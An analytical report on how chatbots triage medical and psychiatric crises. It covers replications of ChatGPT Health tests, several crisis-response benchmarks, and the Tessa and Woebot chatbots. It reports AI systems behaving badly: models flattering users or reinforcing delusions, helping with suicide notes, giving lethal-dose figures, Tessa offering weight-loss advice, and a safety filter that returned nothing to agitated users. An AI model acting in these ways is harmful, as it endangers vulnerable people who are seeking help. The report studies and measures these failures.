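This time free text did worse, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation fixes triage. They attribute much of the 50% to how the answers were scored. Typical advice for the ketoacidosis case without test results was to check glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. Two language models acting as judges had to reduce that plan to one letter, and they usually chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". Of all the free-text answers, 60% gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient.

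The answers differ from the letters in ways that matter to patients. Someone with a ketone meter could follow the conditional plan safely, but someone who is confused or exhausted might remember only "get seen today". A physician judged 20 of 23 responses safe, but one physician's review of a hand-picked sample can't establish how patients would act on them.

The replications show that 52% isn't a stable measure of how a chatbot triages, but not that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, which required a letter answer, the six models rated only 17% of these emergencies too low. The chatbots in the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues also had to choose one of four levels, and they rated an even smaller share of emergencies too low. A forced choice therefore doesn't have to produce a rate of 52%. Part of the gap may come from the model behind ChatGPT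 Health, which the researchers recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini.

Part of the difference may also come from which versions of the vignettes each team used. The 17% covers only the plain version of each vignette, without a friend's opinion or an obstacle to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health rated one of those four plain versions too low, but four answers are too few for a useful comparison. In a separate check with all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a friend's opinion and in only one of the eight with it. A friend's opinion may therefore be a more serious problem for some models than the original study found it to be for ChatGPT Health.

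Physicians disagree about whether the asthma case was an emergency. Ramaswamy's three physicians, who agreed closely with one another across the vignettes, classed it as one under asthma guidelines. The physician who checked Fraile Navarro's data didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible advice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If same-day care were acceptable, most of the 33 errors would depend on whether "24 to 48 hours" is close enough to same-day.

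A reviewer had raised the forced-choice format as a concern before the paper was published. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the answers easy to score consistently, and they added to the paper that this format might miss the hedged advice an open conversation would produce. They hadn't tried any other wording of the prompt. They also argued that tidy vignettes are a best case because real users leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answer that real users can also respond to questions, so we don't know whether the chatbot would do better or worse with them. That seems right, and only a test that lets the chatbot ask questions and the patient reply could settle it.

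### Whether the criticism reaches the banner

Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't discuss the banner, and their replications couldn't have tested it, because it belongs to OpenAI's product and doesn't come with the models they used. Their main objection doesn't apply to it either, because nobody had to translate the banner into a letter to record whether it appeared on the screen.

The artificial prompt could still have affected how often the banner appeared. A person in crisis is unlikely to write under headings such as "Symptoms" and "History", or to finish with instructions about confidence percentages. If the trigger checks the user's whole message, the extra text could make a suicidal statement harder to detect. If it checks the draft answer instead, the word limit and the required letter could have changed that draft. The banner might therefore appear more often than 18% of the time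 in ordinary conversations.

But the prompt format can't easily explain the inconsistency. Within each column of the banner table, all the scenarios used the same kind of prompt, yet one triggered the banner every time and others never did. A trigger that works in one scenario and fails in another with the same format still has a fault that OpenAI would want to find.

### OpenAI's response and what has changed since

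OpenAI objected mainly to the study's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in the real world. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and was still improving safety before a wider release.

This reply is reasonable about the urgency advice but weak about the banner, because someone who mentions suicidal thoughts in a first message shouldn't have to answer follow-up questions before seeing a crisis number. The spokesperson told NBC News that ChatGPT Health refers people to 988 in the same way as ChatGPT, but that describes the intended behavior and doesn't explain why the banner was missing from 183 responses.

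OpenAI has since replaced the models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians also found that the model's answers missed warning signs or referrals less often than answers written by other physicians. These results are encouraging for the generated advice, but they don't cover the Mount Sinai vignettes or the banner. If separate software triggers the banner, a better model won't necessarily improve it.

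On 23 July, OpenAI opened the health features to all adult users in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) reports that Scott Winters had sued the company the day before. Winters alleges that an older model, GPT-4o, dismissed symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs. He wants the court to halt the health product until independent auditors verify that it is safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT should never substitute for medical care. The complaint is about reassurance written by the model, not the crisis banner, but an audit could cover both.

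The wider release makes the banner's behaviour with test results more important. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate health space, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the user allows it. In January, the banner disappeared when the researchers typed normal blood results into the message. Connected records could now bring such results into a conversation without the user typing them. The vignettes are public, so OpenAI or anyone with access could rerun all 14 with the results in the connected records and count the banners again.

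## Generated answers to people in crisis: what large tests found

A fixed reply protects people only from bad generated answers, so its value depends on how often those answers are bad and in what way. A chatbot can misjudge how urgent a situation is. It can also recognise a crisis but leave out something the person needs, or add something dangerous. Several large tests published in 2026 measured these faults, but none followed real people to see what they did after reading a reply.

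### Misjudging the urgency

Weilnhammer and colleagues built their 112 psychiatric cases in sets of four. Each set paired one kind of illness with one kind of risk, such as depression with self-neglect, and varied the urgency from routine care to an emergency needing immediate assessment. A language model turned each case into a message, typically about 560 words long, containing every fact needed to judge the case.

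The fifteen chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of the 415 emergency trials (5.5%), recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. Their explanations often mentioned that the person was getting much worse, but gave the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, partly because the trials reuse the same 28 emergency cases.

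Of the 786 errors at all levels, 763 were recommendations for more urgent care than the case needed. When a case could wait a day or two, the chatbots recommended emergency care nearly half the time. When a case could wait a week, they chose the right level in only 19.6% of trials, which is worse than guessing among the four levels.

The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency more across all the cases, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between the two kinds of error. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels. Suppose two chatbots rank ten patients identically, but one sends the top three to hospital and the other sends the top five. The second will miss fewer emergencies and raise more false alarms, though it is no better at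 judging which patients are more urgent.

A developer can adjust these cutoffs afterwards. The team fitted a rule for each chatbot that converted its labels into more accurate ones, then applied the rule to newly worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy rose, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. The rules may work less well on new cases, and they can't separate an emergency from a milder case if the chatbot gave both the same label.

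A template sent only when the chatbot labels a message an emergency would have missed all 23 trials in which the chatbot underrated an emergency. Flagging low-confidence ratings wouldn't have helped, because the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23. Sending the template for the next urgency level down as well would have caught all 415 emergencies. But the template would also have gone out in every trial where the patient could wait a day or two, and in about 80% of those where the patient could wait a week. A separate check that doesn't rely on the chatbot's judgment might catch some of the missed emergencies with fewer unnecessary templates.

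### Recognising a crisis without doing enough about it

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation had a checklist of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do. A language model usually drafted the checklist, and the clinicians and counsellors revised it and weighted each item by importance. Three language models then judged the replies by majority vote. Their agreement with individual clinicians averaged a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians themselves, so the evidence for this panel is much better than for MATRI's judge.

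The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Models did well when they only had to avoid something. The median pass rate was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% for avoiding moralising. It was 70.3% for practical resources, such as the right crisis service, and 46.0% for de-escalation, which means helping to reduce the immediate danger and distress. The models did not do noticeably better when the person was closer to acting.

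The best-known result is that models missed at least one resource item on a checklist in 35.3% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis. Most of the replies counted in that figure did refer the user somewhere, although the TIME article that reported it, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), carried a summary saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

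Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations more closely:

| Route to human help | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| In the final reply | 82.0% |
| Only in an earlier reply | 12.5% |
| None at any point | 5.5% |

If every reply that met all the resource criteria offered a route to help, these shares imply that the models offered none at any point in about 2% of the crises they recognised, and none in the final reply in about 6%. A template with a crisis number would fix those cases. It would help less in the rest of the 35.3%, where the reply was usually incomplete or too general. A fixed reply that only names the 988 line would probably fail many of the same criteria.

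The team also investigated why models leave these things out. It gave 22 of the models their own failed replies alongside replies that met the missed criterion. In 85% of the failures, by weight, the model could identify the better reply when given the criterion but didn't prefer it otherwise. Some models gave arguments for leaving the resource out.

A template takes this decision away from the model, which is an advantage if the clinicians' standard is right, a question Rein and colleagues leave open. The models' preferences are weak evidence of a considered disagreement, because the models favoured their own writing. They chose the alternative 10.4% of the time when it was the standard comparison reply, but 34.0% when another model had written it.

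Longer replies scored better, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. The model with the highest score on five of the seven dimensions wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the whole group, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first to seventh. Some of that length is useful, since a safety plan takes space. But a person in acute distress may not read 747 words, and the test can't be used to measure whether they would.

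One model sometimes returned no reply, apparently because of a safety filter on the service that ran it. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. As with the ChatGPT Health banner, whether the filter triggered had little to do with how much danger the user was in, but its effect was worse because the user received nothing. Sending a template instead would be an easy improvement.

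### What happens over several turns

Models scored 74.2% on average in single-message conversations and 68.5% in longer ones, nearly all of which had three user messages. The two groups contain different conversations with different checklists, and the longer ones may be harder, so the gap doesn't establish that replies got worse as a conversation went on. Rein and colleagues tried to measure that change directly by having clinicians label each turn, but the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance (kappa of about 0.03), and the team withdrew the measure.

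The judges also scored only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample of 200, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. This is a smaller fault than never offering one, because the user can scroll back, but someone in crisis may not think to. A crisis notice that stays on the screen would solve the problem without repeating the information in every reply.

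Evidence from much longer conversations is more worrying but less controlled. Scale AI's testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and recorded a violation in 18, most often flattering or agreeing with the user in a harmful way. The testers were trying to provoke failures. They also labelled whole conversations, so their results can't show when the safeguards failed. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI weakened over longer conversations, but those tests date from late 2025 and the companies have since replaced the models.

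Longer conversations also give users more ways to be indirect. The company Mpathic ran 300 suicide role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. Explicit statements are also the easiest for a keyword rule to catch, so a simple keyword router would add the least protection in the less clear cases, where the models do worse.

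### Harmful replies

*Between Help and Harm*, the source of the crisis-labelling prompt in the first section, also tested models' replies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues took 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets and ran nearly all of them three times through each of five models. GPT-4o mini scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
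|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column understates how often the models gave harmful replies to people in crisis, because 60% of the messages didn't describe a crisis. When messages described suicidal thoughts, 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's replies and 6.40% of Grok 4 Fast's were harmful. Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about risky behaviour were harmful 14% of the time, but there were only 19 such messages and 8 harmful replies out of 57.

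Under the threshold rule in the first section, a template could therefore be worth sending in a chatbot that uses Grok 4 Fast but not in one that uses GPT-5 nano, even with the same router and messages.

Every model had trouble with indirect requests for information. When a user asked whether a person could hurt themselves without feeling pain, GPT-4o mini, acting as the classifier, labelled the message as self-harm. The same model, acting as the chatbot, answered it as a factual question about the body. This is a strong argument for routing, because a model may be able to classify a message as dangerous and still answer it badly when it isn't instructed to check for danger first. A separate labelling step followed by a template would have prevented this reply, even with the same model.

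Newer models make the most obvious mistakes much less often than older ones. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours. Recent models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

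Transluce could test the old models only through the developers' programming interface, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used. But the difference between the old and newer models is large, and it weakens the case for fixed replies when a crisis is obvious.

The remaining problem is that models help with harmful writing tasks. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the user was describing their own plans, and some helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* reports that these replies increasingly mix help and harm. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the note.

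Replacing a harmful reply with a template has an advantage over adding a crisis banner, because a hotline number leaves the harmful part in place. But novelists and people who have lost someone also write about suicide. A router that replaced every answer on the subject would fail many people who were in no danger, and it would need the earlier conversation to tell them apart from people in crisis.

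### The complaint about formulaic replies

In *Between Help and Harm*, GPT-4o mini often answered people in crisis with an apology, a statement that it couldn't provide the help they needed, and a suggestion to see a professional. The judge usually gave these replies 3 out of 5, and they were the main reason 27% of the model's replies to suicidal thoughts fell in the middle of the scale. The paper warns that such replies may make people feel dismissed and less willing to seek help again.

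This criticism seems to apply to templates too, but much of it concerns what the replies contained. GPT-5 nano's replies also used standard phrases, and sometimes opened with a line about being glad the person had reached out. But they then gave helplines by region, simple calming techniques and clear next steps, and they scored much better. Experts can put all of that in a template and leave out the refusal, which may itself do harm by ending the conversation.

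A template can't respond to the particular things a person has written. The experts who designed the scoring valued this, as did the *DistressBench* clinicians, but neither group measured whether a personal reply makes someone more likely to call for help. The scores also come from a judge whose ratings were within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, while the two human raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

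### When the best reply is a question

Some messages don't contain enough information for a template or a full answer. *CARE-Bench* tests how chatbots handle such messages, using ordinary medical problems instead of psychiatric crises. It rewrites real consultations so that the patient's details arrive in up to three stages, and specifies what a chatbot should do at each stage: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. Eleven models replied in their own words, and GPT-5.5 sorted the replies into these four actions.

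Asking was the right action in 74 of the 269 stages used for the main results. In those stages, the models asked only 19.0% of the time when given just the patient's message. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. When the models didn't ask, they most often told the patient to see a clinician, but not urgently.

For example, ChatGPT answered "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" by first advising the user to sit down and sip water, then listing more than a dozen reasons to call 911 and several harmless causes. It asked only at the end whether the user could walk steadily or had slurred speech, and a dizzy person might well stop reading before then.

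The 19.0% may be somewhat too low. *CARE-Bench* limited replies to about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of the replies written without the instruction. If models tend to put their questions last, as in the dizziness example, the limit would have cut off some of those questions. It may have affected only 4% of the replies written with the instruction, so the 33.5% is more reliable.

The models also differed in how readily they recommended professional care, much as they did with psychiatric cases. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages that didn't yet call for it. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% of urgent cases but recommended unneeded care in 14.6% of those stages. A good question could reduce both errors, because it adds information instead of changing how readily a model recommends care.

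The made-up harms from the first section can be used to estimate when asking is worthwhile. In an emergency, the generated answer did 50 units of harm and the template 10. With no emergency, they did 1 and 3. Suppose that a question always leads to the better of the two replies, but adds 5 units of harm through delay in an emergency and 0.2 units of annoyance otherwise. If p is the probability of an emergency, the expected harms are

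- question: 15p + 1.2(1 − p)
- template: 10p + 3(1 − p)
- generated answer: 50p + 1(1 − p).

With these numbers, asking a question does the least harm when p is between about 0.6% and 26%. Below that range, the burden of the question outweighs its benefit, and above it the delay does too much harm. The escalated messages in the first section's example had a probability of 8.3%, so asking would have been better than sending the template for a typical one. Asking would be a poor choice for "soaked three pads since lunch", where the danger is already clear.

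The calculation assumes that the user gives an answer that settles the matter, which a person in crisis may not do. The question should therefore come with a brief safety instruction, as in the reply that *CARE-Bench* treats as correct for the dizzy patient. The chatbot should also follow up if the user doesn't reply, as the Kenyan PROMPTS service does. Experts can write the question in advance, and clinicians could approve every word. For example, "Where is the pain, and when did it start?" would suit many vague messages.

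The two large tests of psychiatric crises could not measure how well asking the user questions would work. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the chatbots complete messages, so the chatbots had nothing important left to ask. In *DistressBench*, the user's next message is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the chatbot asks.

### What each test counts as success

A hotline number can help a reply pass one test and make almost no difference in another.

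| Test | What makes a reply successful | Effect of a hotline number |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | The right level of urgency | None, since only the level counts |
| Rein and colleagues | Meeting the checklist for that conversation | May meet a resource criterion, but not those for empathy or de-escalation |
| Transluce | Helpful behaviours without harmful ones | May count as a link to human help, but doesn't cancel help with a farewell note |
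| *Between Help and Harm* | Safe, specific and personal support | Improves a good reply but doesn't rescue a harmful one |
| *CARE-Bench* | The right next step | An emergency number helps only if urgent care is the right step |

In *Between Help and Harm*, a user asked about lethal doses of common medicines, and Llama 4 Scout gave figures for several drugs, followed by the number of a poison helpline. The reply received the lowest possible score, though a test that only checked for a helpline would have passed it.

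A fixed reply can score well or poorly depending on the test. One that tells everyone to seek emergency care immediately would be right in every emergency that Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote and wrong in all their other cases. In *DistressBench*, the same reply would miss most of the checklist even in a true emergency. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which describes a benchmark built with more than 80 mental-health experts, criticises earlier evaluations for relying on broad, predefined criteria. Checklists written for each conversation avoid that problem, but they tend to favour replies that a fixed text can't match.

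The tests also cover different generations of models. The most current are *DistressBench*, from October 2026, and Transluce's evaluation, which includes models released up to July 2026. *CARE-Bench* includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test came out between March 2025 and March 2026, and two, Grok-3 and Grok-4, were no longer available through the team's provider by August. *Between Help and Harm* used mainly small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so its harmful-reply rates shouldn't be applied to today's leading chatbots.

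Newer models aren't always better at recognising emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot in each of four model families, and the share of emergencies recognised changed by between −3.6 and +7.1 percentage points from the older to the newer. Results for old models also still matter to services that run them, such as MATRI, whose answers come from GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than any model in Transluce's evaluation.

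## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot before and after generated replies

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in young women. At first it could send only replies that people had written in advance. In 2022 the company that ran it added a feature that generated answers. A year later the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American non-profit that offered Tessa on its website, withdrew it because it was giving users weight-loss advice.

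### The scripted programme and its trial

Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities built Tessa from Student Bodies, an older online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The course worked better when a person guided participants through it, but paying moderators for large numbers of women was unrealistic, so the researchers used Tessa as a cheap substitute. The chatbot led women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, exercise and critical comments. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

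*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomized trial of this version. The researchers assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. In the table, effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the Tessa group improved more.

| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
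| Concerns about weight and shape | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Belief in the thin ideal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times higher | 2.13 times higher |

The effects on symptoms are small, and Tessa changed only one of the two risk factors that were the trial's main targets. The last row matters most. If 90 in 100 women on the waiting list stayed free of an eating disorder for six months (a made-up figure), an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean about 95 in 100 with Tessa. The 95% confidence interval (1.26 to 3.59) would correspond to between 92 and 97 in 100. Since the waiting-list group received nothing, the trial can't show whether Tessa did better than a good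 leaflet would have, but few health chatbots have any evidence of this kind.

### Praise for harmful statements

The developers also read what people wrote to Tessa. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes 52,129 comments from 2,409 users between September 2019 and May 2020. Most of these users came through social media and hadn't completed the study's screening survey, so some may already have had an eating disorder.

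Tessa typically asked an open question, waited for an answer and sent the next line of the script. The script's writers had assumed that users would answer cooperatively. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recall feeling confident and suggested working towards feeling that way more often. Another user, asked for a small healthy-eating goal, wrote "Don't eat" and received a line about patting yourself on the back. A third, asked to list some good qualities, described hating their appearance and having no friends or achievements, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

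No expert would have found these faults by reading the script alone, because each line is harmless until it follows the wrong answer.

The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. After the eating-goal question, for example, Tessa now thanked users for thinking about it. This reply no longer rewarded someone for planning to starve, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't challenge the plan either. For the question about good qualities, the team wrote a second reply for people who struggled to answer. X2AI's software could choose between such replies with a classifier that labeled comments positive, negative or unsure.

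The classifier also made mistakes. Tessa replied "Great!" to a user who had declined a challenge with "No, sorry", because the software counted the answer as a yes.

### A crisis check that misread the user

X2AI's platform also included a crisis module, which keywords could trigger at any point in a conversation. It fired nine times during the study. In one case, Tessa asked how the user might respond differently to negative talk about bodies. The user answered, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations", and the words "hurting myself" triggered a question about suicide. The user said no. The software then looped for ten more lines, until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good.

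The team kept the crisis module despite this, because it might catch a real crisis, but switched off less important triggers such as "change the subject", which had interrupted a user who was suggesting it as a way out of an unpleasant conversation. Keeping the module seems right. It activated nine times in 52,129 comments, or about once in 5,800, so even if every activation was a false alarm, the burden on users was small. The loop did more damage than the question, and the software could have avoided it by returning the user to the exercise after a "no". Chan and colleagues don't report how many of the other eight activations were real crises, or how many crises the keywords missed.

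This checking took little time. Seven reviewers spent at most 60 hours on transcripts over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. From 10 March 2020, after many changes, they read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. But each reviewer covered 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less, which is under two seconds a line, and they had no written standard of what counted as a problem. They didn't count errors by type, so nobody can calculate how much the error rate fell. Some repairs also caused new faults. For instance, after the team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, people who typed "STOP" kept receiving messages.

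*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it contained an AI algorithm, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped choose among replies that people had written, and the developers used it to prevent mistakes like this reply. The reply went wrong because Tessa sent the same line after nearly every answer.

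### How generated answers got in

NEDA began offering Tessa on its website in February 2022, for visitors at risk of an eating disorder but not for those who appeared to have one. Later that year Cass upgraded its chatbots. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023) that the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new responses.

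The feature met a need, because the scripted Tessa handled questions badly. When it invited one user to commit to "NO FAT TALK" and the user asked what that was, it replied that the right response wasn't coming to it at the moment. A question about cutting calories would probably have received a similar evasion, which would have been frustrating but would not have given diet advice. After the upgrade, Tessa could answer questions for which no expert had written a reply.

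NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA wouldn't have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms, but the press reports don't quote its wording. The researchers seem not to have known about the change. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, was no longer involved in its development. In a WIRED article reprinted by the Houston Herald, she said she didn't know how the weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot. On 31 May 2023, Fortune (2023), citing her, still described Tessa as having a limited number of programmed responses.

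An earlier warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending fruit in place of an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The text quickly disappeared. Rauws later said that it was scripted and not produced by generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added it to the script without the researchers' approval.

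Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported a generated answer that fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it "right away". Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

### The withdrawal

In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa. Thompson later denied that Tessa was a replacement. When the closure became national news in late May, many people tried the chatbot.

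Sharon Maxwell, a consultant, had recovered from an eating disorder that began in childhood. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, wrote to Tessa, as a new patient might, that she had gained weight and hated her body. Tessa encouraged "healthy and sustainable" weight loss and, when she asked, gave the same calorie deficit. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent in her screenshots.

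Rauws defended the feature in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), saying that Cass had restricted its data to authoritative sources and that the generated answers carried disclaimers. Tessa did tell users to consult a health professional. But neither safeguard addresses the fault, which was that Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help with eating disorders, for whom it was dangerous. Doctors consider a loss of one to two pounds a week generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, so the advice may well have come from a respectable source. A reviewer who scored the answers only for medical accuracy, without knowing the audience, might have passed them.

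Cass judged about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages to be unhealthy, Thompson told The Wall Street Journal for *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That rate of one in 1,000 is hard to interpret because Cass was judging its own product and the 25,000 presumably include users' messages as well as Tessa's. Most of Tessa's replies may also have had nothing to do with food. It would be far more useful to know what share of its answers to questions about losing weight were unhealthy. That share must have been much higher, given how easily Maxwell and Conason each got the advice. Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

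### What the two versions can be compared on

The trial evidence covers only the scripted version, so it doesn't show that generated replies made a safe chatbot dangerous. Many of the people who exposed the diet advice were deliberately testing Tessa, and the scripted version never went through a similar weekend of testing. The scripted version had also praised a user for remembering being underweight, which could harm someone with anorexia as much as a calorie target could. No study measured harm to users of either version. The generated answers also came from a model from 2023 or earlier, and current models behave differently.

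The two versions differed more clearly in how people could find and correct errors. The researchers could list every reply the scripted Tessa could send, see which user answers each one followed, and rewrite it for all later users. With the generated version, strangers found the errors on a public website. Rauws said that Cass could fix a reported flaw in under an hour, but correcting one generated answer doesn't ensure that a slightly different question will get a safe one. Cass had already dealt with one unsuitable generated answer that year, before the diet advice appeared in May.

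Still, a script gives this control only to people who can see changes to it. The snack advice was harmful whether a person or a model wrote it, and NEDA apparently had no process that would have caught it before release in either case. A contract requiring NEDA's approval for any new source of replies, followed by a test with a few hundred questions about weight, would probably have prevented the scandal, since Conason found the problem with only two messages.

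Fitzsimmons-Craft has continued to work on scripted chatbots. She leads a prevention trial in at-risk adolescents, according to a registry entry from Washington University School of Medicine (2025). The university has also registered *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*, an 800-person trial of a rules-based chatbot; the trial is due to finish in 2029. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked with her on the conversation study, instead built Therabot, a generative chatbot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that concerns about weight and body image fell by an average of 19% among its users at risk of eating disorders, significantly more than in a control group without access. The result is promising, but staff stood ready to intervene, and the trial didn't compare Therabot with a scripted version.

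### A trial that compared both kinds of reply

Woebot Health compared scripted and partly generated versions of its chatbot for mood and anxiety. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to one of the two versions for two weeks in October 2023. All the researchers worked for the company.

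Both versions checked every message for signs that users might harm themselves or others, and offered a list of helplines when they found any. The generative version did not send those messages to the language model. The trial therefore compared scripted and generated replies to ordinary messages while keeping the crisis route the same, which is close to the comparison a developer needs when choosing a router.

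| Measure | Generated | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmed that the chatbot had understood the problem | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction, mean score | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, mean score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Messages exchanged, mean | 267 | 342 |

The first row measures the kind of misreading that was a problem with Tessa. The scripted Woebot failed to describe the user's problem correctly almost a third of the time. The gap between the two versions may be somewhat exaggerated, because it is easy to agree with a model that rephrases what you have just written. Yet users were about equally satisfied with both versions and seem to have had trouble telling them apart. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed their version, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone had to pick one of the two, about two thirds of each group thought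 they had the generative one.

The trial was too small to establish differences in outcome, and it excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan or intent to do so. The crisis check still flagged at least one message from roughly a fifth of the participants. Many of these flags were probably false alarms, but Campellone and colleagues don't report how many, or what the check missed.

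They reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The oddest reply passed because it broke none of these four rules, though it suggested to a user who had written only "hungover" that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

Finding no failures in 2,207 replies is a good result, but it doesn't exclude rare ones. If a chatbot gave a harmful reply once in every 1,000, the rate Cass estimated for Tessa's worst weekend, a review of that size would still have about a one-in-nine chance of finding none. The Woebot participants were also working through set exercises, and nobody was pressing the chatbot for a calorie target.

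## ChatGPT, Claude and the law: other models, banners and required referrals

Woebot kept messages with signs of self-harm away from its language model, but two general-purpose chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, still have a model answer the user when they detect a crisis. The company switches to a different model or adds a notice beside the answer. Laws in California and New York now require some chatbots to refer people in crisis to help, but they leave the rest of the answer largely to the company.

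### Switching ChatGPT to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would switch to a reasoning model at signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI said reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate.

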